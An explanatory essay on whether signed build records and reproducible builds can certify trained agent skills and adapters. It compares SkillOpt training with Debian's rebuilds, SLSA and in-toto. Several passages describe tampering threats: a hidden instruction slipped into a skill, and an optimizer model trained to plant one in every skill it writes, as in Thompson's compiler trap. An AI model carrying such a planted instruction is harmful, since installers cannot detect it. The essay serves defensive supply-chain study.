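# Can reproducible-build provenance certify a learned agent skill that does not replay to the same artifact?

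## What is a learned agent skill, and what could a certificate say about it?

An agent skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps and calls tools such as a command line, a web browser or a spreadsheet library. Practitioners write many skills by hand. Others are produced by training, in which a program lets an agent attempt tasks, scores the attempts and revises the skill until the scores rise. Anyone who installs a skill from a stranger wants to know whether the file is what its publisher claims. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes settle part of that question by rebuilding the program from its source and comparing the result byte for byte. That check usually fails for a trained skill because a second run of the same training usually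 gives a different skill.

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public standard, defines a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file. The file opens with a name and a description of when to use the skill, followed by instructions in ordinary text with no required format. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, documents for it to consult, and templates. At startup an agent reads only the names and descriptions of its skills, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is the unit of text a model reads, on average a little less than an English word). It loads the full instructions once it picks a skill for a task, and opens the other files as it needs them. Authors can add their name and a version number, but these are plain strings, so anyone can enter anything.

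The AI company Anthropic published the standard in December 2025 and gave it to a neutral foundation in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it by then, and developers had published 1 million skills, which had been installed nearly 280 million times. At that scale, most people who install a skill will know nothing about its author.

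### Text skills and weight skills

A learned skill can take two forms. A text skill consists of words and code, like a SKILL.md folder. A weight skill consists of numbers that alter a model's weights, the parameters learned in training. The research literature uses the word "skill" more broadly. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) reviewed 124 papers and found six uses, including memory traces and bare capability labels. Of the six, programs, written lessons and SKILL.md packages are text skills, and adapters are weight skills.

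An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a base model. The most common kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The method freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix W, training learns only two thin matrices, A and B, and the model then computes with W + AB. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A and B share an inner dimension (the "rank") of 8, they hold 65,536 in total. People can share the adapter as a file separate from the model.

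One way to train an adapter is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training program shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. The adapter can be as small as 13 numbers filling 26 bytes, which is all that *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained to bring a model of 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning can also move skills from text into weights. In *SKILL0* (2026), training starts with the skill texts in the model's context and gradually removes them until the model can do the tasks without them.

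A buyer can read a text skill before trusting it, change a line, or hand it to another model, but an adapter is unreadable and works only with its own base model. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the missing document from the adapter. Their best method recovered 39 to 44% of the document's key instructions when training had stored its text in the adapter, but similar methods recovered 1 to 2% when training had covered only behavior, which they consider the common case. An agent did much better by running the model with and without the adapter and writing down the differences. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, its documents restored 58 to 71% of the adapter's gain, which still left a fair part of the adapter's effect undescribed.

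### How SkillOpt trains a text skill

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, May 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and three Chinese universities, is a good worked example because its procedure is so explicit. The method trains a single document, the skill, and leaves all model weights unchanged. A target model carries out tasks with the skill, and an optimizer model reads records of those attempts and proposes changes to the text.

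Before anything else, the program divides the available tasks into a training set, a selection set and a test set, by default in the ratio 2:1:7. It does so with a seed, the number from which a program derives its pseudorandom choices, so anyone who uses the same seed gets the same division. A round of training then goes like this:

1. The target model attempts a batch of training tasks, by default 40, with the current skill in its instructions. Each recorded attempt is a rollout. It contains the messages, the tool calls and their outputs, the final answer, and a score between 0 and 1.
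2. The optimizer model goes through failures and successes separately, in groups of eight, and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. A single failure tends to produce a fix for that one case, while several side by side show an error that keeps coming back.
3. The optimizer model merges the proposals, ranks them and keeps the best few. The default limit is four edits per step at the start of training and falls to two by the end.
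4. The target model attempts the selection set with the edited skill. Only if the average score is strictly higher than the current skill's does the edited version replace it. A tie counts as a failure. The optimizer model sees the rejected edits in later rounds, so that it can avoid proposing them again.

By default, the program makes four passes through the training tasks. From the second pass on, the optimizer model also compares how the same 20 tasks went under the older and newer skills, then writes a block of longer-term advice that must pass the same gate. Finally, the program exports the version with the best selection score as one file. It uses the test set only for the final grade.

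The policy is the model that chose the actions in the rollouts, including its exact weights and settings. In SkillOpt, the policy is the target model, whose weights stay the same across all rounds. When reinforcement learning trains an adapter, each update changes the policy. The transcript is the full record of a run, including every model output, tool result, score and decision.

On SpreadsheetBench, a collection of spreadsheet tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% without a skill and 80.7% with the one that SkillOpt produced. Across six benchmarks, the exported skill files were 379 to 1,995 tokens long after one to four accepted updates, each of which could include several changes to the text. The spreadsheet skill was the longest. It grew from 224 to 1,995 tokens in four accepted updates, and its training used 21.4 million tokens. That is roughly 10,000 training tokens for each token in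 the finished file, and nearly all of that training activity leaves no visible trace in the file.

It is unclear how much of SkillOpt's machinery is necessary. In *SkillOpt-Lite*, Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) dropped the grouping, the memory of rejected edits and the comparison between passes, and beat SkillOpt in most of their own tests. They were right to keep the gate, since a coding assistant that edited the spreadsheet skill without one made it worse. They also point out that SkillOpt's default split left two of the benchmarks with only 10 to 20 selection tasks. With so few tasks, the selection score is noisy and an edit can pass by luck.

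### A spreadsheet skill and its digest

Suppose a small software firm uses SkillOpt's method to train a skill for cleaning up and completing spreadsheets. The proportions in this example are realistic. The firm has 80 training tasks, 40 selection tasks and 280 test tasks. The target model either solves a task or does not, so the smallest possible improvement on the selection tasks is one more task solved, or 2.5 percentage points. The finished skill is about 900 tokens long, perhaps a page and a half of text. A customer receives the file and its digest.

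For customers who run an open-weight model on their own machines, the firm makes a second version. It trains an adapter on the same tasks by reinforcement learning and ships that instead of the text. An adapter as large as the rank-8 ones that Swadha and colleagues studied would contain 21.8 million numbers.

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the function that produces it as one whose result depends on the entire contents of the file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any length and is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same digest. The customer computes the digest of the file that arrived and compares it with the one the firm published. If the digests match, the files match. A mismatch shows only that something differs, whether that is one comma or every rule in the skill.

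A digest is weak protection if it travels with the file, since anyone who can swap the file can swap the digest too. A digital signature deals with this. The firm signs with a private key, and the customer checks the signature with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature assures that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic skills, recommends that authors sign every skill package, and the chipmaker NVIDIA already signs its own. In the layout that NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes, the signature covers the whole folder, so a strict check fails if someone adds a script after signing. The same page states that a valid signature does not prove a skill safe.

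### Four claims about one file

Certifying a skill means giving a third party checkable evidence for a stated claim about it. A certificate for the spreadsheet skill could concern its identity (which file this is), its origin (what it came from), its process (how the firm made it) or its behavior (what an agent does with it). Evidence for one of these claims may not support the next, though it is easy to assume that it does.

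A matching digest and a valid signature show that the customer has the firm's file, but not how the skill was made. The firm could state that the skill came from 80 training tasks and a short starting text of its own when an employee had written the whole skill by hand, or had copied the starting text from a public registry along with an instruction that nobody noticed. The signature would still be valid. A trial run might not expose the false label either, because handwritten skills can perform well. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.5 scored 72.9% with an expert's handwritten skill, not so far below its score with the learned one.

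A certificate can be right about a skill's origin, with every task and both models listed accurately, but wrong about the process that produced it. The firm could have mixed the 40 selection tasks into the training batches, in which case the gate rewarded a skill for fitting tasks the optimizer model had already seen. Shen and colleagues allege that several published methods do something similar by testing candidate skills on copies or subsets of the training tasks. The firm could also have run the training 20 times and shipped the luckiest result, while the certificate describes a single run.

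An honest process can also produce a skill that does the wrong thing for a particular customer. The spreadsheet skill that Yang and colleagues trained contains a rule to write computed values into the cells, even when the request mentions formulas, because the benchmark's grader reads the values. The rule is sound for those tasks, but a customer whose accountants expect the totals to update when a price changes would get fixed numbers. A skill's effect also depends on the model using it. A spreadsheet skill trained on GPT-5.4 raised that model's score by 21.1 points, but the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano gained only 3.0. A claim about behavior therefore has to name the model and the tasks. Even then, a skill can be only partly verified before use, whereas a tool with a fixed schema can be fully checked, according to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026).

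For the skills it calls verified, NVIDIA keeps a catalog entry that ties each skill to a product team, a scan for known risks, a signature, and a "skill card" that lists dependencies and limitations. NVIDIA plans to add standardized measurements of task performance. The entry has no record of training, which is reasonable because these skills start out in a product team's source repository. Leaving out that record would be harder to justify for a learned skill, because its contents come from training.

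### The same recipe, a different file

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes filling the gap with a method borrowed from software. It lists as future work a protocol for skill registries that would verify a skill's provenance through attestations of reproducible builds. Provenance is the record of where, when and how someone produced a file, and from which inputs. An attestation is a signed statement that identifies the file by its digest. A reproducible build is one that anyone can repeat to get identical bytes.

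The customer decides to try it, and the firm hands over everything: the tasks, the starting text, the training code, the names and settings of both models, and the seed. The customer runs the training from start to finish and gets a spreadsheet skill somewhat longer than the firm's. It gives some of the same advice in other words and adds a couple of rules. It may solve about as many test tasks, but its digest is entirely different.

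Published results suggest that such differences are ordinary. Yang and colleagues report two scores on a set of mathematics questions for what should be the same default settings, 61.3% in one table and 56.5% in another. When Shen and colleagues ran SkillOpt with GPT-5.5 on SpreadsheetBench, they got 76.2%, compared with 80.7% in the original results, though the two set-ups may differ in some details.

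When a program is supposed to rebuild exactly, a mismatch is a reason to suspect the publisher or the build machine. A mismatch in the skill gives the customer no such reason, because the file would fail to match whether the firm was honest or dishonest. The adapter is a worse case, because a second training run produces another 21.8 million numbers and the customer cannot compare the two versions by reading them.

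## How does rebuilding a program prove where it came from?

Anyone can read the source code of free software, but most users install a binary, the machine code that a compiler made from that source on somebody else's computer. An intruder on that computer can add code that appears nowhere in the source. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites the company SolarWinds as a real case. In 2020, intruders' software replaced a source file on the company's build machine during compilation. SolarWinds then sent the resulting update, with its own valid signature, to thousands of customers.

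If a second party had compiled the untouched source on a clean machine, the result would have lacked the intruders' code, so the digests would have differed. Outsiders could not have done this, because SolarWinds did not publish its source. The comparison also helps only if two untampered builds produce the same bytes, which they often do not unless developers have worked to make them match.

### The definition and the check

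In *Definitions*, the Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates this work across free software, calls a build reproducible if any party can make bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified artifacts from the same source code, build environment and build instructions. The source is usually one revision in a version control system, or an archive of the files. The instructions are the commands that turn the source into a program. The environment is the hardest to specify. The project's *What's in a build environment?* lists tools and their versions, since nobody expects different compiler versions to produce the same bytes. In some projects, the environment also includes the operating system, processor type, build directory, user name, language settings and time zone.

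When a build machine for Debian, a large Linux distribution, compiles a package, it writes a .buildinfo file that records the environment. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) describes a service that uses this file to set up a matching system, compiles the source again and compares the new package with the one on Debian's download server.

If the two digests match, the two files are the same. If the original machine added extra code, the second machine must have added the same bytes in the same place. An intruder would need to control both machines, or something they share, such as a compiler. Without such control, the match rules out tampering by the original build machine. Each additional rebuilder run by a different party is another machine the intruder would have to break into.

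The definition lets authors and distributors decide which inputs and artifacts count. The firm with the spreadsheet skill could therefore declare the finished text to be its "source" and the zipping of the folder to be its "build". Anyone could repeat that build and get identical bytes, but the match would verify only the packaging, not the training.

### Why the bytes must be equal

A malicious change can be very small. On the processors in most PCs, the instruction to jump if two values are equal has the hexadecimal code 74, and the one to jump if they differ has the code 75. These codes differ by one bit, and flipping it could make a login program accept every password except the right one. A test that only required files to be 99.999% alike would miss this change.

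Equality is also easy to check. In May 2025, software security specialist David A. Wheeler proposed the term "semantically equivalent build" for a rebuild whose differences should not affect how the program works in normal cases. He added that requiring differences to be "not expected" to matter is a loose criterion, while anyone can determine whether two files have the same bits.

Wandersleb (2025) wrote in *"Reproducible build" definition in OpenSSF glossary* that, when cryptocurrency wallets are examined for his site, the files often differ in signatures or compression while all the code and resources are identical. He considers identical code and resources sufficient for security. Levsen (2025) replied in the same thread that reproducing something means rebuilding it bit for bit.

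A stricter version of Wandersleb's idea uses fixed rules to remove named kinds of difference, then requires the rest to be equal. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues take this approach in *No Snake Oil*, which Reproducible Builds (2026) summarized in its July report. They studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. With two automatic rebuilding tools, only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds were identical to the published files. Their own tool established equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. This recovers a lot of useful evidence, but users must also trust the rules, since an attacker could hide a change in whatever the rules ignore.

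### A dispute over the definition

In April 2025 Wheeler drafted a definition of reproducible builds for the glossary of OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security. His draft required the same three inputs: source, instructions and environment. Simon Josefsson, a free-software developer, objected that only matching output matters. If he could rebuild Debian's version of Firefox from the same source in a different environment and get the same bytes, he would count that as verified. Timo Pohl, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, replied that everyone should be able to get the identical output, and that without a specified environment some rebuilders succeed by luck while others fail. Pohl proposed a more formal definition: a combination of source, instructions, environment and artifacts is reproducible if running the instructions on that source in that environment always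 produces those artifacts.

Josefsson is right about builds that match. Identical bytes from a different environment are, if anything, better evidence, because the two builds share less that an attacker could have corrupted. Pohl's point matters when the bytes differ, because if nobody has specified the environment, the rebuilder cannot tell whether the publisher did something wrong or the rebuilder's compiler was too new. OpenSSF's glossary entry, *Reproducible Build*, now follows Josefsson in requiring only the same source code, but adds that information about the environment and instructions is "usually needed".

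The Reproducible Builds project returned to the question at its summit in Vienna in October 2025. According to the notes in Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, participants agreed unanimously to separate the definition from the movement's goals. They wanted the property to belong to a build process and not to a file, and they wanted to treat that process as a pure function in the mathematical sense:

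artifact = f(source, environment, instructions)

Anything not listed as an input must not affect the result. For the firm's training run, the list would have to include everything that determines each word the two models write. Participants also dropped the requirement that humans be able to verify the inputs, so a build can be reproducible even if it starts from an opaque block of numbers. They could not agree on whether a build may fetch files over the network or whether reproducibility should come in levels, and the notes record an "unclear outcome".

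### Where ordinary mismatches come from

Two honest builds of the same program usually differ for mundane reasons. The most common is that they record different times, according to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*. Many build tools write the current date into their output, and archive formats store the time each file last changed, so a package built on Tuesday differs from the same package built on Monday. To fix this, developers set the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to an agreed time, normally the date of the last change to the source. Under Reproducible Builds' specification for the variable, tools replace any later timestamp with that time and leave earlier ones alone, which removes build dates while preserving genuine source dates.

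File order can also make builds differ. Most filesystems do not guarantee the order in which they list a folder's contents, and an archive made from such a list stores the files in that order. Sorting the list helps only if the language setting is also fixed, because different settings order capital and lowercase letters differently, according to Reproducible Builds' *Stable order for inputs*. The same problem can arise inside a program that stores items in an unordered table. In the Rust programming language, developers can often fix it by using an ordered table instead, according to Reproducible Builds' *Stable order for outputs*.

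Other differences come from the machine. Some builds record the folder in which they ran, the computer's name or the user's name. In its list of known issues, Debian advises developers to remove user and machine names or replace them with dummy values. It treats the build folder as part of the environment, so a rebuilder uses the same one. Random numbers must stay out of the output or come from a fixed seed.

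These fixes don't change what the program does for its user, so developers can make them freely. But some Rust programs embed random bytes on purpose as a security measure, according to the April report from Reproducible Builds (2026), and removing those bytes would give up something the developers wanted. Variation in a learned skill is closer to this case, because the words that differ are the instructions the agent will follow.

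### Who rebuilds, and how often it works

Debian has worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade. In May 2026 Levsen reported that rebuilds matched for 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in "forky", the next Debian release, and for 98.3% of those that run on any processor. For the stable release, "trixie", the figures were 95.6% and 91.7%. Debian also runs a stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions. On its undated status page for forky, Reproducible Builds lists 36,485 packages, or 95.4%, as passing. The stress test is harder to pass than a plain rebuild, but users have more reason to care whether somebody can reproduce the packages they actually install, as Gevers (2026) of Debian's release team pointed out.

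The same month, Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it. It also holds back a new version of an existing package if the old version was reproducible and the new one is not. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and packages that already failed may stay for now. Levsen calls full coverage a political decision, not a technical one.

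*Reproducible Builds in July 2025* (Lamb, 2025) reports that SUSE's enterprise system, SLES 16, had reached 99.5% reproducibility by mid-2025. Arch Linux reported 88.5% for itself in Reproducible Builds' *Project Updates* (2025). Docker images, which bundle a program with the system it runs on, rebuild identically far less often. In a study by Solarin that Reproducible Builds (2026) described in February, only 56% of 2,000 sampled repositories produced any image at all. Of those images, 2.7% rebuilt identically without changes to the build set-up, and about 21% did with changes. The large Linux distributions got their results through years of repairs, and a project that has not done that work should expect much lower rates.

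A package is reproducible if somebody could check it by rebuilding it, but Levsen (2025), in *reproducible vs reproduced*, remarked that people really care whether anyone has done so. Independent rebuilders run these checks continuously. Levsen counted five or six such services for Debian, about five for Arch and one for Fedora, and asked for more with the question "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" An experimental tool called repro-threshold uses the rebuilders' results to decide whether a package can be installed. In a demonstration that Reproducible Builds (2026) described in June, it intercepts every package download and requests a signed attestation from two rebuilders before the installation can go ahead. All of the package's dependencies must pass too. On an example system that Levsen showed, 60 of 2,268 installed packages would have failed such a rule.

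### What a mismatch is worth

A mismatch may be evidence of tampering, but it can't prove whether a build was tampered with. The strength of the evidence depends on how often honest builds match. Let r be the share of honest builds that match on a rebuild, and t the share of tampered builds that do. A match multiplies the odds that a build is honest by r/t, which is very large when the rebuilder is independent, because t is then close to zero. A mismatch multiplies the odds of tampering by (1 − t)/(1 − r), or roughly 1/(1 − r).

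For Debian's 97.2%, the factor is about 36, assuming nearly all its packages are free of tampering. If one package in 10,000 had been tampered with, a mismatch would raise the chance that a given package was one of them to roughly 1 in 280. That justifies a closer look, though a harmless cause remains far more likely. For the PyPI packages that Dietrich and colleagues rebuilt, the factor is about 1.2, so a mismatch in the raw bytes is almost no evidence of tampering. For a learned skill, r is close to zero and the factor close to 1, which is why the customer's mismatch was not evidence of tampering either.

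An individual package's history can make the estimate more precise. A mismatch in a package that has always matched deserves more attention than the average suggests. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in August that a developer of Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, had investigated such a mismatch that year, which led to the discovery of a security bug in AppArmor, a component that limits what programs may do. No attacker was involved, but the mismatch was more than a stray date.

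Age, however, can make a reproducible program harder to rebuild. In a study that also appears in the project's July report, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid store had once confirmed as reproducible. They could build 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, or about 78% of all the versions. Most of the failed builds needed a component that was no longer available. A certificate that relies on rebuilding therefore needs an archive of the inputs, and the check is best done early.

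### Bad source and bad compilers

Even a perfect match does not show whether the source is malicious. In 2024 a maintainer of xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems, turned out to have hidden a backdoor in its release archives. Anyone who rebuilt the library from those archives would have reproduced the backdoor. Part of the backdoor was missing from the public revision history, so checking where the archive came from before rebuilding helps. A reviewer still has to read the code.

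The compiler is a subtler problem. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An older copy of a compiler usually compiles the next one. Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognized the source of the login program and added a secret password. He then made it recognize the compiler's own source and add both alterations there. After compiling this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source, and the binary would add them again whenever somebody used it to compile the clean compiler source.

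Ordinary rebuilding does not catch this, because every rebuilder who follows the same .buildinfo file fetches the same compiler, so all their digests agree. Wheeler developed a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It checks a suspect compiler, A, which is assumed to have compiled itself from its source code, s. The checker needs a second, unrelated compiler, T.

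1. Compile s with T. The result, X₁, has different bytes from A, because T generates machine code in its own way, but it should behave as s prescribes.
2. Compile s again, this time with X₁. Call the result X₂.
3. Compare X₂ with A, byte for byte.

If A is a faithful build of s, then A and X₁ behave alike, so they compile s into the same bytes and X₂ equals A. If A contains Thompson's trap, X₂ lacks it and so differs from A. T may have other faults, as long as it does not carry the same trap. A must also produce the same output each time it compiles s, so the method works only for builds that are already reproducible.

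A more thorough remedy is to also build the compiler and all the other tools from source, starting from something very small. Developers call these bootstrappable builds. Levsen (2025) agreed with a colleague that the name should stay separate from reproducible builds, which require only that the same inputs give the same output. In its February report, Reproducible Builds mentions one attempt, Laurent Huberdeau's *pnut*, a C compiler that can build itself from readable source using only a standard command shell.

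In the training of the spreadsheet skill, the optimizer model plays roughly the compiler's role. If someone had trained it to insert a certain instruction into every skill, it could do so again in the customer's run. The customer could not detect this by repeating Wheeler's procedure with a second model. His comparison works because s determines exactly what an uncompromised compiler must produce, but no document determines which edits an optimizer model should propose, so even an uncompromised second model would write a different skill.

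## What does a signed build record prove, and what would one contain for a learned skill?

The customer who failed to reproduce the spreadsheet skill could rely on a signed build record instead. If the firm runs its training on a third party's build service, that service can record which files went in and which file came out, and sign the record. The record describes a single run, so it remains true even if a second run would produce a different skill. How much it proves depends on who signed it and how much of the run the signer could see.

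### From signed steps to signed statements

Developers often write such notes in a format from in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps between source code and finished software. The original in-toto design has the project's owner sign a layout, a file that lists the steps and the public keys of whoever may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of it, called a link, containing the command and the digests of the input and output files. The layout also has rules about how files pass between steps. A typical rule requires the packaging step's input files to match the compiler's output files.

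For the spreadsheet skill, a layout could list four steps: dividing the tasks, training, testing and packaging. A customer would check the layout's signature, check that a permitted key signed each link, and check that the digests match from one link to the next. If an employee edited the skill between testing and packaging, the digests would not match. But the link for the training step would show only its command, inputs and outputs, so the customer would have to trust the performer's claim that training on those inputs produced those outputs.

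A layout can also enforce reproducible builds by requiring several parties to perform the same step and report identical outputs. The firm could not use this rule for training, because two honest parties would report different digests.

The attestation is a smaller unit that works without a layout. According to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, a plain signature on a file carries a single bit of information. The signer and the user must agree separately on whether it means "we published this", "we tested this" or something else. An in-toto attestation includes the meaning in what is signed. The signature covers both a subject, which is the file's digest, and a predicate, which is the claim about that file. One key can therefore sign different claims, for example that a scanner found no malware in a file or that a particular process produced it.

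### What a SLSA record contains

SLSA, which is part of OpenSSF, defines a predicate for build provenance. Version 1.2 describes a build as a job on a shared platform such as GitHub Actions. A developer chooses the job's settings. The control plane, a part of the platform that the developer cannot alter, prepares an environment and runs the developer's commands in it. Afterwards the control plane writes the record. Its main fields are:

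- `buildType`: a web address that identifies the kind of job and explains how to read the other fields.
- `externalParameters`: everything the developer chose, such as a repository and a branch. Anyone who verifies the record must check these values.
- `internalParameters`: settings that the platform chose. Verifiers can skip them, because they already trust the platform.
- `resolvedDependencies`: files that the job fetched, with their digests where the platform knows them. If a parameter names the main branch of a repository, this field holds the exact revision that the job found there.
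- `builder.id`: the platform, including all the hardware, software and people that a user has to trust for the record to be true.
- `metadata`: an identifier for the run and its start and finish times.
- `byproducts`: other files from the job, such as logs, that may help an investigator later.

SLSA's Build levels grade how hard it is to fake the record. At Level 1, the record only has to exist and can be unsigned. SLSA calls forging it trivial, but it still catches honest mistakes such as a release from the wrong revision. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, so a file changed after the build no longer matches it. Level 3 protects the build while it runs. One job cannot influence another, even within the same project, and the developer's commands cannot access the signing key. The record must also list every external parameter.

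If the firm trains its skill on an office computer and writes an unsigned description, it reaches Level 1 at most. It could reach a higher level with the text skill without buying hardware, because the training mostly consists of calls to hosted models, which an ordinary cloud job can make.

### How a customer checks the record

A record protects nobody until somebody compares it with something. Under SLSA, the verifier starts with a list of trusted platforms, their public keys and the highest level at which to trust each one. The check then goes as follows:

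1. Verify the signature with a key from the list.
2. Compare the digest in the record with the digest of the file.
3. Confirm that the record is of the right type, and look up the platform's level.
4. Compare the platform, source repository, `buildType` and external parameters with the expected values. Reject the file if the record contains a parameter that the verifier does not recognize.

The verifier may also check the dependencies, each of which can have a record of its own.

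The producer can publish the expected values, or the source repository can define them. A verifier can also accept the first version of a package and raise an alarm when a later record differs. This last option would suit a firm that retrains its spreadsheet skill every month. The skill's text would change each time, but the customer could still notice if the firm switched to another optimizer model or replaced its training tasks.

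If the firm doesn't want to show its tasks and prompts to every customer, it can use SLSA's verification summary. An auditor reads the full record, checks it against a written policy and signs a short attestation containing the skill's digest, the auditor's identity, the policy, the result and the level reached. The customer checks these fields and trusts the auditor for the rest, so a dishonest auditor defeats the scheme. The customer should also read the policy, because "Passed, Build Level 3" doesn't show whether the selection tasks overlapped with the training tasks unless the policy required the auditor to check.

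### Why SLSA does not require a second build

None of these checks repeats the build. SLSA follows the principle "trust platforms, verify artifacts". Security engineers closely examine a small number of platforms, and software then checks the signature on each file, so the engineers' work does not grow with the number of files.

Rebuilding on two or more independent platforms is an optional way to meet SLSA's requirements. Some builds are hard to make reproducible. A company with secret source code would have to show it to outside rebuilders or maintain several independent build systems of its own. Rebuilders that use the same software are also not fully independent.

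According to SLSA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Level 4 of a stricter early draft required reproducible builds unless the developer could justify an exception, though nobody had to carry out the rebuild. One accepted justification was profile-guided optimization, in which a compiler uses measurements from trial runs of a program to decide how to speed it up. Skill training is similar, since measured performance also shapes the finished file. The current version has no Level 4 and lists reproducible builds among the ideas for a possible future one.

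A training process that never gives the same result twice can therefore have valid provenance, even at Level 3, because the record is only a claim that a particular run took place, not that another run would match it.

Supporters of reproducible builds can reply that this moves trust to the platform rather than removing the need for it. SLSA Level 3 would have hindered the SolarWinds intruders, but according to its specification it does not cover a compromise of the platform, for instance by a malicious insider. An independent rebuild could expose such a compromise. Levsen asked Debian users whether they really want to put all their trust in him, and the same question applies to a large cloud company. The SLSA specification itself gives an example that supports rebuilding. The Go programming language distributes packages through a central service that assembles them, and people trust this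 service because others can reproduce its output independently.

Users of ordinary software can combine the two methods well, checking signatures routinely and rebuilding only when they doubt the platform. If a build service discovers that intruders had access for a month, projects with reproducible builds can rebuild everything from that month and compare. The firm with the spreadsheet skill cannot do this, because a retrained skill would differ even if nobody had tampered with the original. An investigator would have only the model outputs that the firm had recorded and kept. A learned skill therefore needs either a more trustworthy platform than an ordinary program does or a much fuller record.

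### A record for the spreadsheet skill

Suppose the firm runs SkillOpt's method as a job on a hosted Level 3 platform, with hosted models as both target and optimizer. The table shows where each part of the training could go in the record and whether a digest can pin it, so that nobody can substitute something else later. The harness is the program that gives the target model tools, passes back results and collects its answer.

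| Part of the training | Field | Can a digest pin it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished skill folder | `subject` | Yes |
| General description of the method | `buildType` | No, the field holds a web address |
| Repository with the training code | `externalParameters`, with the exact revision in `resolvedDependencies` | Yes |
| Prompts, batch size, edit limits and seeds | Files in that repository | Yes |
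| Starting skill | `resolvedDependencies` | Yes |
| 80 training, 40 selection and 280 test tasks | `resolvedDependencies`, one entry per set | Yes, even if the tasks stay secret |
| Harness, spreadsheet library and grader | `resolvedDependencies` | Yes |
| Target model | `externalParameters` | Only if the firm has the weights |
| Optimizer model | `externalParameters` | Only if the firm has the weights |
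| Rollouts | `byproducts` | Yes, once they exist |
| Accepted and rejected edits | `byproducts` | Yes, once they exist |
| Selection scores at each gate | `byproducts` | Yes, once they exist |
| Platform, run identifier and times | `builder.id` and `metadata` | No, the platform vouches for them |

The firm should keep most settings in the repository instead of listing them as parameters. SLSA recommends this because a verifier needs to know which parameter values are acceptable, and that is harder when there are many parameters. If the prompts, seeds and edit limits are stored in repository files, the digest of one revision pins them all.

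The three task sets need separate digests so that an auditor with access to the files can confirm that no selection task also appears among the training tasks. A customer without access learns only that the firm has committed to particular files and cannot swap in cleaner ones when someone complains, because the digests don't reveal the tasks.

Listing the starting skill in a build record can reveal that training changed nothing. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Trace2Skill, a training method with a gate much like SkillOpt's. On five of the six benchmarks for which they compared token costs, the gate kept the human-written starting text of 17 to 85 words. A seller could still market that text as learned from experience, but a build record would let anyone see that the output's digest equals the starting skill's.

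The harness can matter as much as the skill. Jin and colleagues found that an 18-word skill raised the small model Qwen3.5-9B's score on a set of reading questions by 66.2 points in a minimal harness. The same skill added 2.2 points in a harness that also imposed an answer format and passed errors back to the model. A customer could learn little from the firm's selection scores without knowing which harness produced them.

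Most of the material is rollouts. With 80 training tasks in batches of 40, four passes give eight steps. If each step includes 40 attempts at training tasks and 40 at selection tasks, the firm has 640 rollouts, not counting the comparisons between passes and the final test. The record needs only a digest and an address for one large archive of them. SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file as a byproduct and reserves that field for files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce. Rollouts fit that description well.

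The rejected edits belong in the archive too, because they influenced later proposals. The scores show why the program accepted or rejected each edit. For example, an entry might show that the program accepted an edit because the current skill solved 27 of the 40 selection tasks and the edited version solved 28.

A digest of the archive shows that nobody has altered it since the platform signed the record, but not that its contents were accurate. The firm's training program wrote the log, so the log is only as reliable as that program. The customer has some protection because the record identifies the program's exact revision, and a reviewer can read the code to see what it logs.

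### The model that has only a name

The entries for the two models are the weakest in the table. If the firm used open weights and ran them inside the job, the platform could compute a digest of the weights as it would for any other file. With a hosted model, the firm sends text to a provider and gets text back. The record can contain the model name the firm requested, the name the provider returned, the time, and perhaps an identifier for each request, but the platform cannot check any of these.

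A provider can change the weights, numerical precision or hidden instructions behind a model name. Dated version names reduce the problem, but a customer still has to trust the provider not to change a dated version. Sharif has written an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards, proposing a chain of signatures from training data to model output. According to the draft, no production system signs each output in a way that binds it to a specific model version. The firm therefore can't identify the model as well as it can the other inputs to the spreadsheet skill, even though the model wrote most of the skill's text.

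The target model's name is still worth recording. Jin and colleagues trained a skill with SkillOpt on Qwen3.5-9B and gave it unchanged to the stronger GPT-5.6-sol, whose score on a question-answering benchmark fell from 62.0% to 13.6%, mainly because the skill made it fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. A customer who sees the target model's name at least knows to test the skill before using it with another model.

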